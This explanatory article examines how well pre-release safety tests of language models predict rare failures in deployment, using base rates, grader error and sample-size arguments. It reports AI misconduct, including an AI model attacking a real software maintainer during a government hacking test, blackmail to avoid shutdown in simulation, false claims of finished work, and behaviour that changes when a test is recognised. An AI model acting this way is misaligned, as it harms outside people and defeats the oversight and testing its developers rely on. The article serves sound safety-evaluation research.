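# Do Test Results Predict Rare Failures of Deployed Language Models?

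## What is predicted, and what counts as the outcome

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them for harmful or dishonest behavior before release. Their staff and outside researchers write prompts to make a model break its rules, question it, place it in staged situations, or have it continue real conversations that users had with an older model. They use the results to predict how the model will behave in public use. After release, someone can check the prediction by counting how often the model failed. The check is hardest for failures that are both rare and severe, because there are few to count.

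Suppose a model deceives the user in 2% of test scenarios. If its next hundred million conversations all resemble those scenarios, and the model behaves as it did in the test, about two million will be deceptive. But testers usually write scenarios to make deception likely, so ordinary conversations may rarely resemble them. If only one conversation in 100 does, the estimate falls to 20,000 deceptive conversations, and if one in 10,000 does, it falls to 200. These estimates leave out deception in situations that nobody thought to test.

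*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety tests, gives a formula for this correction, which multiplies the share of test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries in the same category. In one of the review's examples, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of a test's self-harm prompts and answered the other 2.2%. About 5 in 10,000 queries in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, concerned self-harm. Multiplying the two shares gives roughly 1 answered self-harm query per 100,000 queries. Treating this as a failure rate assumes that the model answers real self-harm queries as often as it answers the test prompts, and that every answer is a bad one. The second assumption is doubtful when the person asking wants help. Yu and colleagues advise testers to call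 the test figure an "empirical rate" rather than a "probability".

Four terms distinguish these quantities. *Elicited behavior* is what a model does in a situation set up to test it. The 2% is a rate of elicited behavior. A *deployment failure* is an output or action in real use that meets a stated definition of harm or misconduct. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, here a hundred million conversations. The *base rate* is how often the failure occurs per unit of use, before taking any test result into account.

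OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, gives both an elicited rate and an estimated base rate for violations of the harassment policy. About 18% of GPT-5.5's replies broke the policy on prompts chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of replies would break it in ordinary use, after replaying recent user conversations and having GPT-5.5 write the last reply. The two figures differ by a factor of about 300 but are compatible, because error rates on the difficult prompts "are not representative of average production traffic", according to OpenAI. The lower figure is also a forecast, since OpenAI made the estimate before release.

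### Predictive validity and its criterion

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with aptitude tests. They call the later outcome, measured separately from the test, the *criterion*, and the degree to which a test result forecasts it *predictive validity*. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), which is about job performance in the US military, gives an example with 400 imaginary recruits. Of the 100 with low test scores, 47 later do unacceptable work, compared with 16 of the 200 with middling scores and 2 of the 100 with high scores. The correlation between score and performance is 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Such a test is useful for hiring even though two of the high scorers do unacceptable work.

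An employer can draw up this table because hundreds of people each have a score and a later record. A developer has perhaps five or six released models in one family, so the same table would be far less informative, at least when each model counts as one case.

The National Research Council considers the criterion itself the harder problem. In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike described an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of selecting or training someone, which no actual measurement captures. A practical criterion is deficient if it omits important parts of that goal, and contaminated if something irrelevant influences it. The armed services had traditionally used training grades as their criterion because they were easy to get and fairly reliable. But the grades came largely from written tests, so they rewarded verbal ability and might not show whether a recruit could operate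 the equipment.

Both faults can arise with language models. A sample of chatbot conversations that leaves out business customers is a deficient record of how a model behaves in use. Whether a label is contaminated depends on what its reader wants to measure. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, a reply is deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The tests included questions about images that the testers had removed, questions that needed a web search when the search tool returned only errors, and impossible coding tasks. In real traffic, OpenAI put deception at "1.6% of the time", close to the imaginary 2% above. The label covered lies about what a tool had returned, as well as made-up citations and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. It would be too broad for measuring deliberate lying, but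 may be about right for measuring how often users are misled.

Predictive validity is easy to confuse with convergent validity, social scientists' term for the agreement of one test with another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea of convergent validity to 56 tests of AI models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checking whether tests said to measure the same thing rank 53 models in a similar order. Every number in this comparison comes from a test. Two tests of deception could agree perfectly because both use multiple-choice questions, even if neither predicts anything about real conversations.

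Researchers do not always distinguish between the terms. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses "predictive validity" for the correlation between how models describe themselves on a questionnaire and ratings of their answers to another set of prompts. The term is partly justified because the ratings are a separate measurement, but the researchers wrote those prompts too, and the calculation includes no deployment outcomes.

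A test's realism is also distinct from how well it predicts failures. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses "ecological validity" for how closely a test setting approximates deployment. A realistic test may well predict better, but researchers still have to compare its results with what happens in deployment. An artificial test could also predict well, if models that fail it more often also fail more often in use.

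### Four claims a test can support

"The test predicts deployment" can mean at least four things:

- The failure is possible.
- Model A fails more often than model B.
- The rate will rise, or fall, when a new model replaces an old one.
- The rate will be some number per 100,000 turns, a *turn* being one reply by the model within a conversation.

Each claim needs its own evidence. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) states that validity belongs to an interpretation and use of results, and that evidence for one use "doesn't validate the others".

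In a hypothetical example, testers run 1,000 scenarios on each of three models. Model A fails in 2% of them, its predecessor in 3%, and a competitor's model B in 1%. After release, failure counts from real use become available.

| Claim drawn from the test | Test result | Real use, per 100,000 turns | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A can fail in this way | 20 failures in 1,000 scenarios | 6 | Yes |
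| A fails more than B | 2% against 1% | 6 against 9 | No |
| The rate falls when A replaces its predecessor | From 3% to 2% | From 10 to 6 | Yes |
| A's rate in use is 2%, or 2,000 per 100,000 | 2% | 6 | No, about 333 times too high |

The ranking could be wrong if model B fails mostly in long conversations and the test contained only short ones. A forecast can also be close to the actual rate but wrong about whether the rate will rise or fall. If the old rate was 10, the forecast 11 and the result 9, the forecast was only about 22% too high, but it predicted a rise and the rate fell.

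A single clear example of a failure shows that the failure can happen in deployment, provided that the test conditions can arise there. If the tester had to switch off a filter that every real user faces, the example shows only what the model can do without the filter. A test that finds no failures shows much less, because the failure may need a prompt that nobody tried.

Developers often publish test results that rank models. In its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its instructions allow. Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in public use, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. This is good evidence that Sol oversteps more than Astra in that test, but it does not show what share of Sol's real tasks go wrong or guarantee that none of Astra's will.

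A published rate can also change because the testers changed the mix of scenarios. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* averages the rate of covert actions over 24 test environments. Adding more environments in which a model tends to deceive would raise that average even if the model stayed the same. Comparisons between models tested on identical environments are less sensitive to the mix, which is one reason to trust a test's ranking of models more than the rates it reports.

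A developer that can look at real use after release can score the claims separately. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) propose three checks: whether any important kind of misbehavior turned up that was missing from the list made before release, whether each known kind became more common or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the real ones. They call the last check the most ambitious.

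### The unit of the count

A failure rate has no meaning without its unit, and the same failures can look much rarer per turn than per user. Model A fails on 6 of every 100,000 turns. If a conversation has eight turns, 100,000 conversations contain 800,000 turns and 48 failures, or 48 failing conversations if none has more than one failure. If each user has 20 such conversations a week, 100,000 users produce 16 million turns and 960 failures a week, so up to 960 users, nearly 1 in 100, could meet a failure. A rate per user also needs a time period, because the share of users who meet a failure would be larger over a year than over a week.

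These conversions assume that failures are spread evenly, but often they are not. If each conversation with a failure has four of them, the same 48 failing turns occur in only 12 conversations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a real example of this kind of clustering. It estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures describe users' situations, not failures by the model. If, for illustration, 100,000 users sent 50 messages each, 1,500 messages would show such signs, but they would come from only 150 users, an average of ten each. If those messages were spread evenly across all users, nearly 1,500 users would have sent one. Converting one figure to the other requires knowing how many messages people send and how concentrated the affected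 messages are among users.

The right unit depends on the failure. For an insult, a single turn is enough. OpenAI has written, in a post on how ChatGPT recognizes context in sensitive conversations, that signs of self-harm risk can be spread across messages. Someone who reads only the last reply may miss them, so the conversation is the better unit. For an agent, a model that carries out work with tools such as a browser or a code editor, the task is usually the natural unit, because deleting the user's files at step 150 can outweigh the 149 good steps before it.

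Incidents are the coarsest unit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how, in May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The change produced bad replies in many conversations, but a list of incidents would probably count them as one.

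### A bad output and a resulting harm

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she wants to hurt herself, and the chatbot's reply encourages her. Under the definition given earlier, the deployment failure has occurred once the reply appears, whatever she does next. She may call a friend, she may only be testing the chatbot, or she may injure herself. Even if she does injure herself, it can be hard to say whether the reply caused the injury, since people in distress also injure themselves after conversations in which the chatbot answered well.

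The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has separate terms for the two events. In the definitions that Ezell and colleagues quote, an AI *incident* is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury to a person. An AI *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The encouraging reply is a hazard, and if it contributes to an injury, there has been an incident.

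The number of injuries depends on several quantities, and a safety test usually measures only one of them. Suppose the user mentions wanting to hurt herself in 50,000 of the hundred million conversations, and the model's reply is dangerous in 2% of those, or 1,000 conversations. A separate filter may stop some of these replies before the user reads them, which is why OpenAI expects fewer violations in real use than it estimates for GPT-5.5 alone. If 900 replies get through and one in 100 contributes to an injury, we would expect nine injuries. If one in 1,000 does, we would expect fewer than one. Nobody has a well-founded value for that last fraction, and it may differ greatly between a bored teenager and someone in crisis. Halving the number of dangerous replies therefore may not halve the number of injuries, a point that Yu and colleagues make about toxicity scores.

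Dangerous replies are easier to measure than injuries because they are numerous enough to count and the developer has them on its servers. People care about injuries, but these are much rarer, happen out of the developer's sight, and have causes that are open to dispute. Most published checks of forecasts use replies. A good forecast of replies is useful, but it may not help much in predicting injuries.

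### How outcomes become data

A *grader*, which can be a person or a model, decides whether each conversation contains a failure. At the scale of a large chatbot, the grader is nearly always another language model with written instructions. Williams and colleagues fix those instructions before release and use the same ones afterwards, so that a change in the definition of failure isn't mistaken for a change in behavior. However, if the grader overlooks some kind of failure, it does so both before and after release, and the forecast can look accurate even though the predicted and observed figures are both too low.

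The richest material for graders is *production traffic*, the real conversations and tasks that a released model handles. It contains both the failures and the exposure, so graders can calculate a failure rate. Developers hold most of it, and privacy rules and users' settings limit what even they may read. Production traffic also records only what happens in the conversation. In the example above, it would contain the dangerous reply, but it would include the injury only if the user came back and mentioned it.

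*Incident records* start with an event that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. They are the main source of data on harms outside the chat window. Ezell and colleagues point out that contributions to the existing databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive material such as the model's reasoning. The records are therefore a selective sample of what happened. They also don't show how many conversations each system had, so ten reports about one chatbot and five about another do not establish which fails more often per conversation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that harms from scams, blackmail and similar criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

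## What adversarial and cooperative testing can each predict

Testers elicit a model's behavior before release in two main ways. In *adversarial testing*, they search for inputs that make the model fail. They may reword a forbidden request until the model answers it, or set up a situation in which cheating is the easiest way to finish a task. In *cooperative testing*, they ask the model about itself through a questionnaire, a choice between options, or an open conversation. Neither method samples ordinary use, so neither directly measures how often a behavior occurs in deployment. Both can still reveal things about a model that would appear rarely or late in ordinary conversations.

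### The case for each method

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, illustrates what adversarial testing can add. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real person unconnected to the test. It submitted a malicious change to software the person maintained and created fake accounts to press for the change to be approved. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they install.

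Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restaged the episode with a simulated internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 went on attacking in every sample, even with all 16 signs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Ordinary users would almost never create this situation, let alone repeat it dozens of times with different details changed. By doing so, the testers learned that evidence of harm to a real person had no visible effect on the attacks.

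The main attraction of cooperative testing is coverage. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that tests reach only a small fraction of the situations a released model may meet, and that long tasks with tools are expensive to stage. If a model could describe its own conduct accurately, developers could ask it about situations they can't build. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw an analogy with people, whose strongly held values sometimes precede a crime, and hope that a model's values could likewise give early warning of risky behavior.

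Some evidence suggests that models have stable leanings that testers can ask about. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models showed stable preferences, and the more capable models had stronger and more coherent ones. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. A tester looking for dishonesty might well want to follow up on that last result.

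### From a successful attack to a rate

In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor in a simulated setting to prevent its own shutdown. According to the company's account, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do similarly harmful things. Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no such case in real use. Both statements can be true because the tests showed that the behavior was possible, while its frequency also depends on how often users put a model in such a position.

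The relation is a sum over all the situations that occur in use:

**rate = sum over situations of (share of use × failure probability)**

A situation here is a class of conversations, and each conversation must belong to exactly one situation. A situation's share of use is the fraction of all conversations that belong to it, and its failure probability is the chance that a conversation in it contains a failure.

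Suppose a model has only two kinds of conversation. In 1 of every 10,000, the user presses it to finish an impossible task, and the rest are ordinary requests. The model fails if it falsely claims to have finished that task or to have done any other work.

| Situation | Share of use | Failure probability | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 99.99% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
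| Impossible task under pressure | 0.01% | 20% | 20 |
| All use | 100% | | 30 |

If a tester finds a wording that makes the model lie about impossible tasks 60% of the time, but users don't write that way, the real rate is still 30 per million. If users start giving the model impossible tasks ten times as often, the rate rises to about 210 per million, even though the model and its test results haven't changed. If the model also failed on 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests, those would add 100 failures per million, five times as many as the impossible tasks do in the table. An adversarial search would probably miss these failures, because a tester would have to read about 10,000 ordinary conversations to find one.

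Attacks can also exaggerate the failure probability within a situation. Each exact prompt has its own *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response to it shows the behavior. Suppose users create a situation with 100 equally common prompts, of which 99 produce the failure 10% of the time and one produces it 90% of the time. The failure probability for the situation is 10.8%, but a tester who searches for the most effective prompt will report 90%.

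The correction by Yu and colleagues, described earlier, amounts to one term of the sum, and their figures for Claude 3 Haiku show how much the shares can matter. The model failed to refuse 19.4% of a test's prompts about violence and extremism and 15.2% of its sexual prompts, so violence looks like the larger problem. But sexual content made up 5.93% of real queries in their data, against 0.79% for violence and extremism. Multiplying gives about 9 answered sexual queries per 1,000 and 1.5 answered queries about violence, which reverses the order. (The paper prints 1.2 and 11.5 for these two products, but its own inputs do not give those results.)

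### Self-reports and stated choices compared with behavior

If models could report their own failure probabilities, a cooperative test could fill in that column of the table for many situations at once. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with nine models, running three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They took nine existing tests of behaviors such as lying under pressure and split each into conditions. In the sycophancy test, for instance, each condition was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked the models to predict their own rates.

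When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their measured rates. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, about a quarter of what a perfect forecaster could have reached given the noise in the measurements. Asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves worked just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models seem to have drawn on general knowledge of AI assistants and hardly at all on knowledge of themselves. The measured behavior of other models predicted a model's rates much better, with a correlation of 0.53.

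The models also described themselves favorably. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description estimated their own rate to be, on average, 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it wouldn't do something is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

Questionnaires have much the same problem when used to compare models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, the study of 25 models mentioned earlier, Juan Manuel Contreras put 300 questions to each model 30 times and collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts, 300 of which were rated by 151 people. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings was 0.09. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, though with only 25 models even that could be chance. For caution it was −0.14, so models that described themselves as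 more cautious were, if anything, rated slightly less cautious.

Contreras also found that, on a trait he calls responsiveness, self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with model graders' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The gap was only just statistically significant. If it is real, a developer who relied on model graders would think the questionnaire worked much better than it does.

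Other results range from weak to modest. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' self-described personality traits do not consistently predict their behavior in tasks. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), the relation was negative for several traits. The best result is from *AgentHabit* (2026), which covers 14 models and 23 aspects of how they handle everyday tasks. When models said which behavior was typical of them, they named their most common one 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

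A model's choices may be more informative than its descriptions of its values. Chiu and colleagues asked two models which of 16 values mattered more to them, then inferred a second ranking from their decisions in 3,000 invented dilemmas. Privacy ranked first in both models' decisions, although both had placed it 14th when asked. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with only 16 values, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. The values inferred from decisions helped predict how models behaved on HarmBench, which tests compliance with harmful requests.

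Even a model's choices don't always carry over to a new setting. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models weighed a partner's payoff and the environment more heavily in one-off choices than in strategic games.

A model can evidently give the right answer about a situation and still act against it. The restaged AISI attack is the starkest example. After about four edits to its summary, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in six of the seven models they compared, although for three of the six the gap was no longer clear when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

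None of these studies used outcomes from deployment. The AISI work started from a real incident, but the researchers measured the behavior in simulations. The results therefore show that self-reports predict test behavior poorly, but they don't show how well self-reports predict behavior in real use. They are unlikely to do much better there.

### Agreement between safety tests

Adversarial tests at least record what a model does, and a developer might hope to establish how safe it is by combining several of them. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four tests for agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of past agent work are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo check whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in its material, and AgentHarm checks whether it carries out harmful tasks.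 Only five models completed AgentDojo, but 18 completed all of the other three.

Those three tests ranked the 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest on AgentHarm and the second-worst on InjecAgent. On R-Judge it labeled only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest figure in the group. Its good AgentHarm result may partly reflect incompetence, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The tests measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't discredit any of them, but none can replace the others.

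The audit also shows that correlations based on only a few models can be misleading. With seven models, the rankings from R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A developer with five or six released models would face the same problem when checking whether test scores predict failures after release.

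Two of the tests, AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, did agree. StrongREJECT is a set of forbidden requests, which Wang, Han and colleagues wrapped in known tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Across 19 models, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97) after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. The researchers call this convergent evidence because both tests score how far a model goes along with harmful requests, but they state that none of their measures estimates harm in deployment. AgentHarm scores had no clear relation to whether the same models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation 0.13).

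Agreement of this kind makes it less likely that a score depends on quirks in one test's prompts. But both tests estimate the probability of failure when someone asks for something harmful, and neither measures how often that happens in real use. Suppose both find that model C complies with 30% of harmful requests and model D with 10%. If 1 in 100,000 of C's conversations contains such a request and 1 in 10,000 of D's does, C will fail 3 times per million conversations and D 10 times. A third test of the same type could agree with the first two and also be wrong about which model fails more often in real use. Tests can also agree because their graders make the same mistakes, and in the audit both tests used graders from OpenAI's model family.

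### Models that recognize a test

A measured failure probability may also be wrong because the model behaves differently in tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or detectable, that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test of its conduct may behave better, or it may behave worse if it concludes that the people and computers around it are simulated and nobody real would be hurt.

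Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real cases of some situation, and that it recognizes 60% of test runs as tests. If it misbehaves in 1% of the runs it recognizes and 5% of the rest, the measured rate of misbehavior will be 2.6%. If it instead treats the tests it recognizes as harmless simulations and misbehaves in 20% of them, the measured rate will be 14%.

Several experiments have deliberately changed models' awareness of being evaluated. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values slanted their answers, with and without a note at the top of each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. Steering, another technique, strengthens or weakens a pattern in the model's internal activity. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) used it on patterns linked to evaluation awareness and changed how often models complied with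 harmful requests, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026).

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to suppress evaluation awareness in two models. If the models had been hiding a self-preservation bias during tests, the measured bias should have risen, but it rose in neither. So a tester can't apply one standard correction for awareness to every model and every kind of failure.

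Newer models recognize tests often enough to obscure whether safety has improved. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Mythos 5 had raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Better training may have improved behavior, but the researchers could not say how much of the drop came from that and how much from recognizing the test.

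The opposite doubt applies to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which might have held back on the real internet. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning included a statement that its tools' results were fabricated. The attacks broke its instructions either way, and AISI's separate report on the model, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), describes the effect of this awareness as an open question.

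Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says that nothing around it is real, because in the July incident Mythos 5 called a real person a simulation and attacked anyway.

More realistic tests should make it somewhat harder for models to recognize that they are being tested, but perhaps least in tests for severe failures. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from clues in the task itself. Testers can make the tools more convincing, but a task with very high stakes may still look like a test because few people give models such tasks in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a developer an assessment because the model mentioned being in a test too often.

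### Decisions that need a rate

Adversarial testers can fairly object that they never set out to forecast failure rates. Petri, the automated tool that AISI used for its hacking exercises, has one model set up situations for another and probe its responses. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) notes that Petri's creators recommend it for finding behaviors quickly and broadly, and warn that its scores are meaningful only relative to one another. That is enough for many purposes. If a prompt extracts instructions for a weapon, even one user typing it might be too many, and a developer who learns of it can start on a fix without knowing how many users would.

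The objection is weaker when applied to how people report test results. Of the 210 safety tests that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% had a pass or fail percentage as their main or only measure, and some of these tests' creators called such figures probabilities. Readers can reasonably take a probability of unsafe behavior as a forecast.

Some decisions also require a failure rate. One is whether to release a model with a known flaw that the developer can't fully remove, which depends on how many people the flaw would affect. Another is how much monitoring to pay for. In the two-situation example, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 3,000 failures daily at the original rate and 21,000 if impossible tasks became ten times as common. A team that can review 5,000 conversations a day could check all 3,000 failures if a filter picked out exactly those conversations, but it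 couldn't check all 21,000.

Anyone choosing between two models needs to know at least the ratio of their failure rates in their intended uses. Gautam and colleagues compared two models, Borealis and Gemma 3, for Norwegian public services, and found that the safer choice depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk. They advise buyers to look at the share of critical failures as well as the average score, since an average can hide them. On their scale from 0 to 100, a model that scores 100 in nine scenarios and 0 in the tenth has a higher average than a model that scores 75 in all ten, 90 against 75, even though only the first has a critical failure.

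For the most severe failures, a developer may need only good reason to believe that the rate is below some very low limit, rather than an exact rate. But even a long, unsuccessful search for attacks doesn't establish that a failure will occur less than once in a billion conversations.

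## How low base rates limit what can be learned

A developer who wants to show that a failure is very rare can grade a random sample of ordinary conversations instead of searching for attacks, but the sample has to be very large. A sample of one million conversations will probably contain no failures whether the model fails once in 10 million conversations or once in 2 million. The developer probably couldn't tell these two rates apart, although one is five times the other.

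### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the developer grades n conversations correctly and finds no failures. If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution of

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

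Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 in n after n trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. If an operation has caused no deaths in 100 patients, its death rate could still be as high as 3%.

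To get the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 10 million, a developer needs about 30 million conversations with no failures. If the sample contains one failure, the developer needs about 47 million. For the same reason, a replay of past conversations, like the one by Williams and colleagues, can't reliably detect failures below a certain rate.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, and people who treat it as an estimate can overstate the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the overstatement grows when they combine several probabilities. Suppose 30 million conversations contain none of 20 kinds of failure. Each kind has a bound of 1 in 10 million, so adding the bounds gives 20 in 10 million for failures of any kind. Counting all the kinds together gives a bound of 1 in 10 million from the same data.

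Low base rates can also distort comparisons between models. If a new model has no failures in 1 million conversations, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 per million. If its predecessor had 10 failures in 10 million conversations, its observed rate is 1 per million. Comparing the new model's bound with the predecessor's observed rate would make the new model, which had no failures, look three times worse.

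### Comparing two models

Properly comparing two models' failure rates takes far more data than bounding one model's rate. Suppose one model fails once per 10 million conversations and another fails twice as often. The developer grades the same number of conversations from each and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference, in either direction, if there is none. She also wants an 80% chance of detecting the real difference (80% power).

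What matters most is how many failures she finds. Say the two samples contain 69 in total. If the models were equally safe, each failure would be as likely to come from one as from the other, like the result of a coin toss. The first model would then have between about 26 and 43 of the failures 95% of the time. If the second model really fails twice as often, the expected split is 23 to 46, and the first model's count will be 26 or lower about 80% of the time. (These figures use the bell-curve approximation, and an exact test needs slightly more failures.)

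If the first model fails once in 10 million conversations, the developer must grade about 230 million of its conversations to expect 23 failures, and the same number from the second model. The number depends heavily on how much the models' failure rates differ. She would need roughly 10 million conversations per model if the second failed ten times as often as the first, but about 4.3 billion per model if it failed only 20% more often.

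A service with 100 million conversations a day produces 230 million in less than three days. So the developer may have plenty of conversations after release, but someone still has to grade them accurately.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

A grader's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly labels as failures. In a million conversations with one true failure, a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it also catches the true failure, each flagged conversation has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a true failure.

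In a 1955 paper on base rates in psychological testing, the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen pointed out that if a condition is rare enough, a clinician who ignores the test and declares everyone healthy will make fewer mistakes than one who relies on it. Likewise, a grader that called every conversation harmless would make one mistake in the million instead of about 1,000, but it would be useless. A grader's overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of its value for finding rare failures.

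Epidemiologists have a standard correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. In the terms used here, it is

**true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

*Sensitivity* is the share of real failures the grader catches. The formula subtracts the expected false alarms from the flagged share, then corrects for the failures the grader missed.

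Correcting the flagged rate for a grader's known error rates works well when failures are common. If a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate reviews a million conversations, of which 1% are failures, it flags about 9,000 real failures and 990 harmless conversations, or 0.999% of the total. Subtracting the 0.1% false-positive rate and dividing by 89.9% (the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate) gives 1%, the correct rate.

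If only one of the million conversations contains a failure, the grader will flag about 1,001 on average, but chance will often move that number up or down by 30 or more. With 980 flagged conversations, the formula gives a rate of −22 per million, which is impossible. With 1,040, it gives 44 per million, which is 44 times the true rate.

A larger sample reduces this chance variation, but the developer must also know the false-positive rate very precisely. If the rate is 0.11% and she believes it is 0.10%, the formula will give about 110 failures per million no matter how many conversations she grades. To measure the false-positive rate with a standard error of half a millionth, she would need to run the grader on about 4 billion conversations already known to be harmless. She would also need a better grader to confirm that those conversations were harmless.

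The practical remedy is for people to reread every conversation the grader flags. In 30 million conversations, the grader would raise about 30,000 false alarms, and reading them at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, which a large company could pay for. But rereading doesn't recover the failures the grader missed. If the grader catches only half of all failures, finding none in 30 million conversations supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 2 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10 million. To measure how much the grader misses, people must also check conversations it didn't flag. They should preferably sample more of the suspicious ones, because a small random sample would contain almost no failures.

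### Failures that come in groups

All these calculations assume that conversations are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more or less likely. In practice, the same user may return with the same problem, or a working attack may spread.

Suppose the 30 million clean conversations came from a million users with 30 each. If failures depended entirely on who the user was, each user's other 29 conversations would add no information after the first. The developer would have only a million independent observations, and the bound would be 3 in a million, 30 times weaker than if all the conversations were independent.

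For cases in between, survey statisticians use the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between two conversations of the same user. With 30 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. The 30 million conversations give as much information as about 7.7 million independent ones, so the bound is roughly 4 in 10 million.

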